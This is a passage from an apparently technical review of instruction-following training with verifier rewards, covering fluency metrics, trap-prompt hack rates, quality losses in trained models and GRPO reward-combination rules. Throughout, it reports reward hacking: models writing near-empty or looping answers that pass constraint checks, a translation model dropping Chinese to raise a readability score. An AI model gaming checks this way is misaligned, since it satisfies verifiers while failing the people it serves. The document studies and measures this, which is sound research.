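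*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) let the user raise the strength of the control from zero, where fluency was unchanged, until the balance between attribute and fluency was acceptable. The researchers measured perplexity with a different pretrained model, but noted that others had questioned how well perplexity worked for open-ended text. They therefore also asked people to rate fluency and averaged three ratings per text. Both of these older studies include a human check, which the newer judge ratings lack.

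*LingGen* (2024) is the work closest to modern verifiers. It used exact programs to set target attributes, such as sentence length, and to measure how far the text missed them. It also used perplexity and human fluency ratings, because a text can score well on its targets and still be ungrammatical or illogical. Curves of control against perplexity are still used, for example in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), which controls sentiment and toxicity.

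Low perplexity shows only that the text was predictable to the scoring model. The six-word loop that an over-optimised model wrote in answer to the flower-shop problem would have extremely low perplexity. If the scoring model gives each word of the first copy a probability of 0.01 and every later word 0.99, the perplexity over 162 copies is about 1.04, close to the minimum of 1. A correct solution would have a higher perplexity because its next word is sometimes uncertain.

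Perplexity computed without the request in the context also can't detect an answer to the wrong question, and a false statement can be as predictable as a true one. A good answer may still have high perplexity if the constraint demands odd text, such as a French word at regular intervals.

Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-2 Large, which gave a mean perplexity of about 20 for text from a constrained-decoding method, which restricts the words a model may choose, and about 65 for text from GPT-4o. The paper treats this as a ranking of fluency, but a more cautious reading is that the much older GPT-2 assigned a lower probability per token to GPT-4o's text.

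Small changes to the perplexity formula can alter how systems rank. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) compares perplexity with SLOR, a related score that corrects for how common the words are. On texts with several controlled attributes, one system came fourth of nine by perplexity and eighth by SLOR. *Mix and Match* (2022) calls perplexity "not a perfect indicator of fluency" but keeps it as a supplement to human judgement, which is a reasonable use for it.

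### Trap prompts and the Macro Hack Rate

The trap prompts of Guo and colleagues, which they call trip wires, measure the shortcuts themselves by means of each prompt's list of telltale patterns. The summary score is the Macro Hack Rate:

MHR(π) = (1 / |T|) × Σ hit(I), summed over all prompts I in T

T is the set of trap prompts and |T| is their number. The model π answers each prompt, and hit(I) is 1 if the answer matches at least one pattern on that prompt's list, and 0 otherwise. Matches on 6 prompts out of 50 would give a rate of 12%. Each prompt counts once, so an answer that copies ten placeholders raises the rate no more than an answer that copies one.

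The method needs no judge, so it is inexpensive to run and repeatable, and it does not penalize honest but clumsy answers. But it is easy to evade. If the prompt asks for a blog title, the answer `<<Blog Post>>` is nearly as empty as a copied `<<title>>`, but a search for `<<title>>` would miss it. A model that answered "config" to everything could get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues plot IFEval accuracy against "hack resistance", defined as 1 − MHR, much as older charts plotted control against fluency. High hack resistance means that the model avoided the listed shortcuts, not necessarily that it answered well.

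In the published algorithm, the function that computes the reward also logs trap matches, but the value it returns doesn't depend on them, so training can't teach the model to avoid the listed strings. Developers can still bias the measure if they try many training settings and keep the one with the lowest match rate, because this selects for models that happen to avoid the patterns. A second set of traps, used only once at the end, would guard against that.

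Judge ratings used for evaluation should also be kept separate from the training reward. In some comparison runs, Yoon and colleagues used their rating prompt as part of the reward. Those models scored well on response quality, as expected of models trained on the evaluation itself.

### What leaderboards report

Yoon and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis assesses instruction following only by whether answers satisfy the constraints in IFBench, and that several technical reports for frontier models do the same. An Artificial Analysis staff member quoted by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) said the company adopted the benchmark because developers cared about whether models follow user instructions and because IFBench was hard even for the best models.

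In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, the average of several benchmarks that it uses as its headline score. It did so because IFBench was saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the leading models well enough, not because of concerns about answer quality. The later version 5.0.1 of the index also omits IFBench.

However, Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench separately, and the criticism applies there. According to its methodology, a program scores the answers to 294 questions, each attempted five times. The public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, far above the best scores at the benchmark's release. It also lists cost, time and token counts, but has no rating of whether the answers served the request.

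The company already uses LLM judges to assess quality elsewhere, including in pairwise comparisons of how well a model's work is analysed and presented, so adding a quality score to IFBench would not require a new kind of test. Until that score exists, token counts can serve as a rough warning sign. The leaderboard counts the tokens in the final answer separately from those in the reasoning, and a model with a high pass rate and unusually short answers would deserve a closer look.

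## How much quality is lost in trained and released models

### Tülu 3 before and after IF-RLVR

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from each stage of training, so researchers can swap one stage for another and compare the results. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the checkpoint from the DPO stage with IF-RLVR and compared the resulting model with the institute's own checkpoints on six benchmarks: IFEval, IFBench, AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BBH (reasoning tasks).

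| Tülu 3 8B checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| After DPO and the original RLVR stage (the released Tülu 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| After DPO and IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

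IF-RLVR added 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench, but it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.2 points, more than half of the 21.1 points that DPO had added. Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" AlpacaEval 2 and similar evaluations, which understates a loss of over a third of the win rate. AlpacaEval adds no constraints, so obeying them cannot explain the fall. The judge's preference for long answers may account for part of it if the score is not length-controlled.

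Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by 2.3 points at most. Their questions have a single correct answer, so a terse reply can be as correct as a full one. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and reasoning ability while its ordinary answers got worse.

A verifier reward does not always have this effect. The RLVR stage of the released Tülu 3 also used IFEval's constraints, mixed with mathematics problems, and the model's AlpacaEval score rose by a point. But its IFEval score rose by only 1.3 points, so the training had changed the model much less.

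The introduction of the IFBench paper gives a slightly different rise on IFBench, from 28.9 to 45.9. The 28.9 is the score of the released Tülu 3, not the DPO checkpoint where IF-RLVR started, and the results table gives 44.6 for the trained model.

Pyatkin and colleagues report an AlpacaEval score of 1.1 for the model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base. They did not evaluate the base model itself because it lacks a chat template (the format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns), so the paper does not show whether training raised or lowered the score.

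*Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model's GSM8K score of 15.3 with a score of 92.1 for "Qwen2.5-7B" and concludes that IF-RLVR lowered the model's mathematics score by 76.8 points. The comparison is misleading because the 92.1 appears to come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different starting point that had already gone through full post-training.

### Five model settings

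Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR as the baseline for their own method, which gives a second set of before-and-after results with repeated evaluations. They trained models in five settings. Four used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The fifth used the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on the ten-point scale, with a drop in every setting.

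Quality fell by an average of 1.55 points, or 44% of the 3.51 points the models could have lost on a scale that starts at 1. In the Qwen3-1.7B run without thinking, quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 while constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22% to 41.44%, and the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Across the five settings, the drop in quality and the rise in constraint satisfaction were both largest on the word-level constraints.

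Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three rubric-based benchmarks. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by human experts, FollowBench adds constraints to a request over five levels of difficulty, and ComplexBench combines constraints through conditions and sequences. The benchmarks have nine metrics in total, giving 45 comparisons across the five settings. IF-RLVR improved on the starting model in only 14 of these comparisons.

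Three of the nine metrics appear below, each as the score before and after IF-RLVR. The format score covers both layout and length.

| Model setting | ComplexBench utility | ComplexBench format | FollowBench answers that meet every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 | 53.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 | 64.7 → 64.1 |
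| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 | 67.7 → 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 | 65.3 → 58.9 |

Utility fell in every setting, while format improved in four out of five on the same benchmark. ComplexBench's lexical score, which covers the use of words, also fell in every setting. This is more surprising because the training constraints included many rules about words. Whatever the models learned about satisfying those rules did not carry over to the word-related requirements that a judge checks.

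The 45 results are not independent, because three of the metrics summarise the same FollowBench answers in different ways, and some of the 14 gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Where the gains occurred is more informative than their number. IF-RLVR improved 9 of the 18 metrics in the two thinking settings, but only 5 of the 27 in the other three settings.

Thinking before answering may help a model meet a constraint without dropping content. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the thinking runs also used a higher learning rate and allowed much longer responses, and the 4-billion-parameter thinking model trained for three epochs instead of four. Quality still fell on IFBench with thinking, which only made the loss harder to see on benchmarks with other kinds of constraint.

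### Losses that the constraints did not force

Yoon and colleagues used a transition analysis to separate avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. They grouped the prompts by whether the starting and trained models each passed, then compared the two models' average ratings within each group.

On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points across the five settings. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable. On prompts that both the starting and trained models passed, quality fell by 1.26 points. Meeting the constraints did not require this loss, since the starting model had already met them with better answers.

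The difference of 0.79 points between the two figures is not a reliable measure of the quality lost by obeying the constraints, because the two groups contain different prompts. The constraints that the starting model failed were presumably harder on average, and harder constraints may cause more unavoidable loss as well as more avoidable loss.

Yoon and colleagues give no figures for the prompts on which the trained model failed, but their averages allow a rough estimate. After training, about 45% of answers passed and 55% still broke a constraint. Quality fell by 1.55 points overall. The passing answers can account for only 0.7 to 0.9 points of this, depending on how many of them were to prompts that the starting model had also passed. Ratings of the failing answers must therefore have dropped by an average of 1.1 to 1.5 points from the starting model's answers to the same prompts. This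 estimate assumes that every setting behind the published group averages had the same mix of groups.

The models also lost quality on prompts where they failed to meet the constraint, which is further evidence that they were not simply prioritizing the constraint over the request.

### Released models

OLMo 3 is a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its reinforcement learning stage included prompts with verifiable constraints alongside other tasks. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of its checkpoints, each with one taken after DPO and its counterpart taken after RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR model satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers. As in the controlled runs, its answers were also less probable under the DPO model given only the request.

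These pairs matter because they come from a developer's ordinary training, not from an experiment on verifier rewards. For the same reason, they cannot show which part of the training lowered the quality. If the stage also includes mathematics, for example, that training could make a model's prose terser even without word-count checks. There are also only three pairs, all from one recipe. If the stage had no effect on quality and the pairs were independent, quality would still fall in all three one time in eight.

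With no earlier checkpoints of frontier models to compare, Yoon and colleagues gave each model the IFBench requests with and without the constraints. All the models answered well without the constraints. Adding the constraints lowered quality ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints. Models whose developers had used reinforcement learning for instruction following, including DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tended to satisfy many constraints but write low-quality answers.

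In their example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given the request alone and wrote a substantive explanation that the three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier but was rated 2.00. An explanation of any length can contain five numbers, so the model could have met the condition and avoided almost all of the 7.33-point drop.

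The comparison across models is weaker evidence than this single answer. The models differ in size, data and the many other tasks they were trained on, so the correlation does not show that verifier rewards caused the low ratings. Some negative correlation would also appear without reward hacking, because obeying constraints unavoidably loses some quality, and a model that obeys more of them loses more. Comparing models only on prompts that both pass would remove this effect.

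### Studies that found little or no loss

Several groups have trained models on constraints and reported no loss of quality, or even an improvement. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained two models with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The Tülu 3 checkpoint from before DPO rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, from 6.3 to 7.0 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, and from 78.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval, but gained slightly on MT-Bench and three points on GSM8K. Peng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training leaves general capabilities intact.

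Their reward used code to check hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and an LLM judge to check soft ones, such as style and content, which made up about 78% of the total. Rewarding content encourages the model to keep it. The Tülu 3 checkpoint also had little quality to lose, since it had not yet gone through preference training. Even after its large gain, it scored far below the 39.9 that Peng and colleagues measured for the released Tülu 3.

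One ablation by Peng and colleagues comes closer to IF-RLVR because only the code checks supplied the reward. In that run, the Tülu 3 checkpoint improved from 68.4 to 74.7 on IFEval but fell from 63.0 to 59.0 on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints drawn from real use, including style and logic. With the full reward, the same checkpoint reached 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench. They give no AlpacaEval score for the run with code checks alone, so their best evidence that training did not harm capabilities does not cover verifier-only training.

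Zeng and colleagues did test verifier-only training, and their results are the most direct challenge to the findings of Yoon and colleagues. They divided VerInstruct into prompts with hard constraints and prompts with soft ones, then trained each of four models separately on the hard-constraint prompts, the soft-constraint prompts and the full set. The table gives the share of prompts for which each model satisfied every constraint before this training, after training on hard constraints only, and after training on the full set.

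| Starting model | IFBench: start / hard only / mixed | CFBench: start / hard only / mixed | FollowBench: start / hard only / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 / 31.6 / 29.6 | 44 / 49 / 51 | 61.4 / 69.0 / 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 33.7 / 35.7 / 37.8 | 57 / 60 / 60 | 73.1 / 75.1 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5 / 25.2 / 25.9 | 55 / 57 / 57 | 67.3 / 67.8 / 67.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.7 / 25.9 / 24.5 | 17 / 22 / 25 | 50.4 / 53.7 / 53.6 |

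CFBench and FollowBench both include constraints that no simple program can check, and training on program-checked ("hard") constraints improved every model on both. Over all five benchmarks in *Precision over Diversity*, hard-only training had the higher average for two models and mixed training for the other two, by less than a point each time. These averages, from the paper's table, do not support the abstract's claim that models trained on hard constraints consistently outperform those trained on the mixture. But hard-only training matched the mixture with 22% of the prompts and without an LLM judge in the reward.

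To explain the transfer, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly the trained models attended to different parts of the prompt. After hard-only training, the model attended more to the request and less to the constraint, the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned to ignore the request. They rightly describe attention as a qualitative proxy, because a high attention weight does not show how the model uses the information.

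A case study in *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the text lost in training was never useful. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on university-level science problems with constraints such as stating units or checking assumptions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The trained model passed 450 of IFEval's 541 prompts under strict scoring, compared with 435 for the original. Most of the improvement came on constraints that extra text can break, such as length limits and bans on punctuation. When asked for an advertisement entirely in JSON, a structured data format, the original model added an introduction and wrapped the JSON in a code block, while the trained model returned only the JSON. The trained model also kept a blog post about Japan under the requested 300 words and, by the researchers' account, still told a coherent story.

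These are real improvements, and they show that a shorter answer can be a better one. But the case study has large gaps as evidence about quality. Su and colleagues examined the 48 prompts that the trained model newly passed. The net gain was 15, so the model also newly failed 33 prompts, which they did not discuss. They did not rate the quality of any answers. Nearly half of the gain on IFEval was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and 30% of the reward in the reinforcement learning stage depended on getting the scientific answer right, so an empty response could not earn full reward.

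### Why the studies might disagree

No one has yet run an experiment to find out why some models lose quality and others do not. The explanations below are hypotheses that can be only partly tested with the published results.

Scores can only be compared within one paper, because the same benchmark name can refer to different measurements. Peng and colleagues report a CFBench score of 74 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Zeng and colleagues report 44 and Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, report 47. The model that Peng and colleagues trained from Tülu 3 scores 72 in their own paper and 41 in *SEIF*. Differences this large would hide any effect of training.

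CFBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer meets its constraints, including soft ones, but not whether it is as full or useful as it could be. A two-sentence reply in the right tone might satisfy every criterion and still get a low rating for quality. The ComplexBench results fit this explanation, since format scores rose in most settings while utility scores fell in all of them. But the choice of benchmark cannot be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues also used FollowBench and found clear falls for two models and little change for the other three, whereas all four models of Zeng and colleagues improved. The training must have differed too.

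IF-RLVR attaches constraints to requests at random from a list of templates, whereas VerInstruct derives them from existing answers. A language model listed constraints that a good answer already met, and a script set a length constraint based on the answer's actual length. At least one full answer to each prompt therefore satisfied the constraints, barring mistakes by the language model. If a good answer has 220 words and the constraint asks for about that many, a one-word reply fails, so training rewards near-empty answers much less than it would with a ban on repeated words. This is consistent with the earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, in which answers did not shrink when most of the reward depended on required content.

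One result seems to contradict this. Peng and colleagues also trained on VerInstruct, and with code checks alone their CFBench score fell, while the hard-only models of Zeng and colleagues improved on the same benchmark. The difference may arise because Zeng and colleagues removed the prompts with soft constraints, whereas Peng and colleagues appear to have kept those constraints in the prompts without scoring them. Their model would then have been trained on many instructions that had no effect on its reward, and it may have learned to neglect them. Under IF-RLVR, the request is also an unrewarded instruction, because it appears in every prompt but no verifier checks it. If this explanation is right, the harm comes less from program-checked constraints themselves than from the unrewarded instructions that accompany them. But the models and other settings also differed, so the comparison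 is only suggestive.

The studies that showed no visible harm to quality also changed their models less, at least as measured by IFBench. Zeng and colleagues' hard-only training raised their four models' scores by 0.7 to 5.2 points, and the released Tülu 3 scored 3.4 points higher than its DPO checkpoint. IF-RLVR raised scores by 19.1 points in Pyatkin and colleagues' study and by about 18 on average in Yoon and colleagues'. Quality might hold up during the first few points of improvement, while the model learns to drop preambles and count, and deteriorate once these easy gains run out. That would fit Goldstein and colleagues' observation that answers got shorter between steps 180 and 390.

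*SEIF* provides a little independent evidence on training length. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds of steadily harder instructions. Training for three epochs per round gave lower scores than training for two on all six of their benchmarks, including 55.9 instead of 57.7 on FollowBench. On WritingBench, the benchmark closest to response quality, the difference was only 0.4 points, and both models stayed more than five points above the starting model. The reward came from an LLM judge, so the run supports the idea that training can go on too long but is little evidence of how fast a verifier reward lowers answer quality.

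The amount of training is also hard to separate from the choice of constraints. IFTrain resembles IFBench more closely than VerInstruct does, so a large gain on IFBench may reflect the type of constraint as well as the amount of training. Researchers could separate the two by training the same model separately on each set, saving checkpoints at regular intervals, and comparing the quality of answers at equal levels of constraint satisfaction. The amount of training would be the better explanation if quality changed in the same way on both sets, and the type of constraint would be if quality fell earlier on IFTrain.

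## Ways of combining the verifier reward with a quality score

In several of the studies that found little or no loss of quality, part of the reward depended on something a program could not check. Developers who want the same protection for a verifier reward add a quality score, and must then decide how to combine the two into one training signal. Below, V is the verifier result, from 0 to 1, and Q is the quality score, from 0 to 10.

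### Rules that produce a single reward

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | V + w × Q/10 |
| Product | V × Q/10 |
| Logical AND | 1 if V = 1 and Q ≥ t, otherwise 0 |
| Step bonus | V + α if V > 0 and Q ≥ t, otherwise V |

The developer chooses the weight w, the threshold t and the bonus size α. A step deduction instead subtracts α from passing answers that score below t.

*AutoRule* (2025) uses an unweighted sum. It adds the share of rules that an answer meets, as checked by an LLM judge, to the score from a reward model. The share lies between 0 and 1, but a reward model's score has no fixed range, so the balance between the two depends on the reward model's scale. Peng and colleagues list both averaging and multiplication as ways to combine their code checks with their judge's result.

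For their comparison runs with a judge, Yoon and colleagues adapted a step bonus rule from Pyatkin and colleagues. They set the bonus at 0.1 and the threshold at the judge's mean score over the training data. Because their V is the share of constraints met, an answer that meets only one of five constraints can earn the bonus.

If a prompt is so easy that every passing answer exceeds a single fixed threshold, or so hard that none does, the bonus is the same for every passing answer. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) instead sets a threshold for each prompt, equal to the average reward-model score of eight answers from a much larger model. This method scored higher than length penalties, judge-based penalties and stronger KL penalties on ruIFEval, a Russian counterpart of IFEval, but that benchmark measures compliance with constraints rather than the quality of answers.

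### Four answers under four rules

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, and the model gives four answers:

- A passes the check, is nearly empty, and gets a quality score of 2.
- B passes, is a good answer, and gets 7.
- C fails, is a good answer, and gets 8.
- D passes and is nearly empty, but it fools the quality score and gets 9.

The table uses a threshold of 5 and a bonus of 0.1.

| Answer | V | Q | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 2 | Product | AND | Step bonus |
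|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |

How A ranks against C depends on the rule. The step bonus puts A a full point ahead, the product puts it slightly ahead, and AND scores them equally. The weighted sum ranks A higher if w is below about 1.67 and C higher if w is above that. Which ranking is right depends on the use. A program that reads JSON cannot use a good answer in the wrong format, but a person who wanted an explanation would prefer C.

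No rule in the table ranks B above D, whatever the weight, threshold or bonus, because the two answers have the same V, D has the higher Q, and none of the rules lowers the reward when Q rises. Changing the rule therefore cannot correct a faulty score, but it can reduce the effect: AND and the step bonus give B and D the same reward, while the sum and the product give D more. A tie may still not be enough if empty answers are easier for the model to produce. A rule that withheld the reward from suspiciously high scores could rank B above D, and Yoon and colleagues' method does this with a likelihood score, but the developer then has to know where the score stops being reliable.

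*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding the verifier reward and the quality score with multiplying them, on two coding tasks. The quality score comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's answers from human ones. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the model could easily cheat the verifier, and the discriminator could easily detect the cheating. Cheating answers still earned a positive reward under the sum, but the product reduced it to zero. On bug fixing, the two rules performed about equally well. The product helped where the quality score caught the fault, as it does for answer A, but it would not have helped with answer D.

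Repairing the score itself can have a large effect. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO, and an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the starting model only 33.2% of the time. They then added a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability score and still summed the rewards in the same way. The share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred the trained model 71.5% of the time.

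They also tried a different way of combining the original scores, which reduced the non-Chinese share to 5.6% without any repair. This worked because non-Chinese text scored badly on accuracy, and the new method gave accuracy more influence. No change in the relative influence of V and Q would expose the fault in answer D, because neither score reflects it.

### How GRPO changes the weight of a small bonus

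Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a bonus of 0.1 can have a much larger effect than its size relative to the pass reward of 1 suggests. The argument below is derived from the GRPO formula, not from experiments.

If all eight answers in a group pass and four earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The answers with the bonus get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as in a group where four answers pass and four fail. A bonus of 0.001 would give nearly the same result, because the standard deviation shrinks along with it.

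If four answers fail, four pass, and two of the passing ones earn the bonus, the failures raise the standard deviation to about 0.53. The advantages are +1.09 for passing answers with the bonus, +0.90 for passing answers without it, and −1.00 for the failures, so the bonus raises a passing answer's advantage by only about 0.2.

| Passing answers out of eight | Passing answers with the bonus | Gap in advantage due to the bonus |
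|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.00 |

The auxiliary term's influence jumps when every answer in a group passes the verifiers. Such groups are rare early in training and common later. If each answer passes independently with the same probability, all eight pass in 0.4% of groups at a pass rate of 50%. This rises to 43% of groups at a pass rate of 90% and 92% at a pass rate of 99%. The auxiliary term therefore dominates training once nearly all answers pass.

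The model first learns to meet the constraints and then gets most of its training signal from quality. This can be useful, but it also means that errors in the quality score have the most influence late in training. With a weighted sum, even noise gets full weight. If all eight answers pass, and four have a quality score of 7.00 and four have 7.01, the advantages are still −1 and +1.

Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). Without the division, a bonus of 0.1 separates passing answers by 0.1 in every group, including groups where all the answers pass and the bonus is the only signal from the reward.

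This solution can create another problem. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct format. After training with standard GRPO, 76.3% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, although the average accuracy of the calls was almost the same (29.3% compared with 30.2%). Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The derivation above suggests another possible reason, which they did not test. The division gives a small reward full weight in groups where the large one doesn't vary, so without it the format reward may always have been too small to matter.

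Dropping the division did not help in the translation experiment either. Ichihara and colleagues found that without it, 70.7% of outputs were not in Chinese, slightly more than with standard GRPO.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues and Liu and colleagues propose a similar change to GRPO. They calculate a separate advantage for each reward before adding them:

A = w_V × (V − mean of V) / (standard deviation of V) + w_Q × (Q − mean of Q) / (standard deviation of Q)

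The means and standard deviations are still computed over the group. Ichihara and colleagues use equal weights, while Liu and colleagues also allow unequal weights.

The change was made because a reward's influence in standard GRPO depends on how much it varies. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for a very large group and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the final advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If V has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the quality term has one of 0.05, the correlations are about 0.995 and 0.1. After separate normalisation with equal weights, both are about 0.71.

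A developer may not want quality and compliance to have equal influence. In the group with four failures, a separately normalised bonus creates a gap of 2.3 between passing answers, which is larger than the gap of 2.0 between passing and failing on V. The gap is 2.3 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001, so a developer who wants quality to count for a tenth as much as compliance has to set w_Q to a tenth of w_V.

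With weights of 1 and 0.1, the bonus adds advantages of about ±0.1, rather than ±1, in a group where every answer passes and half earn it. However, Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. If every answer in the batch passed, the batch's standard deviation would also be about 0.1, and the rescaling would bring the bonus back to ±1. By this calculation, GDPO makes the shift towards the quality term more gradual but does not prevent it.

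*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, gives another argument for separate normalisation. If developers add the rewards first, GRPO cannot distinguish two answers that have the same total for different reasons. At a weight of about 1.67, for instance, the empty answer A and the non-compliant answer C have the same total. This is a fault only if the total does not reflect what the developer wants, because answers that the developer values equally should get the same advantage.

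The more serious problem is that dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that this can happen when one reward rises as the other falls, because the standard deviation of their sum can then approach zero. Verifier rewards are vulnerable to this because short answers often pass with low quality, while full answers often fail with high quality. Normalising each reward separately avoids the cancellation but still amplifies small differences within one reward. The paper adds a small constant to each denominator, which prevents division by zero when a reward is exactly constant but does not solve the problem when quality scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

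Separate normalisation did better in most of the measurements. In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues found that it raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% (means of five runs). In the translation experiment with the unrepaired readability score, it raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.7%. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes models trained on two rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, one based on agreement among a model's answers and the other on its confidence. Adding the rewards before normalising lowered accuracy, and confidence influenced the update about ten times as strongly as agreement.

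These tasks differ from open-ended instruction following. The closest test is Ichihara and colleagues' experiment on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general requests. One reward came from a reward model that tends to give long answers higher scores, and the other was highest when an answer was about as long as a reference answer. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the two rewards separately gave scores of 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues argue that staying close to the starting model is the best behaviour when two rewards conflict. This avoided a large drop in either score, but it left both almost unchanged, so the training achieved very little.

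### Making one reward conditional on another

Changing the weights may have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens, with separate rewards for correctness and length. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

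Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the easier reward should depend on the harder one.

In instruction following, the verifier reward is often easier to earn than a high quality score, because a nearly empty answer can earn it. An answer should therefore earn the verifier reward only if its quality is high enough, as the AND rule requires. The intent check used by Guo and colleagues is one such quality test. A step bonus instead counts quality only if the answer passes the verifier, and answer A keeps its full verifier reward.

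Under the AND rule, if no answer in a group both passes the verifier and reaches the quality threshold, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, even if some answers came close. When constraints are hard to meet, developers may therefore need a rule that gives partial credit, at least early in training.

### Constrained optimisation

Instead of fixing a weight, a developer can set a target for quality and let training find the weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form as one main objective, with the other preferences as limits that the model has to respect. A developer might maximise the average verifier result on condition that no more than 10% of answers score below 5 for quality. The training objective is then

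L = average of V − λ × (share of answers with Q < 5 − 0.10)

The multiplier λ sets how strongly low quality is penalized. It rises when more than 10% of answers score below 5, and falls when fewer do.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this method with GRPO. They show that adding the rewards before normalising interferes with the multipliers, because changing one λ changes the shared standard deviation and so the effective weight of every other reward. Their solution is again to normalise each reward separately.

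They tested it on GSM8K, with short answers as the main objective and constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Mean tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Multipliers, rewards added first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
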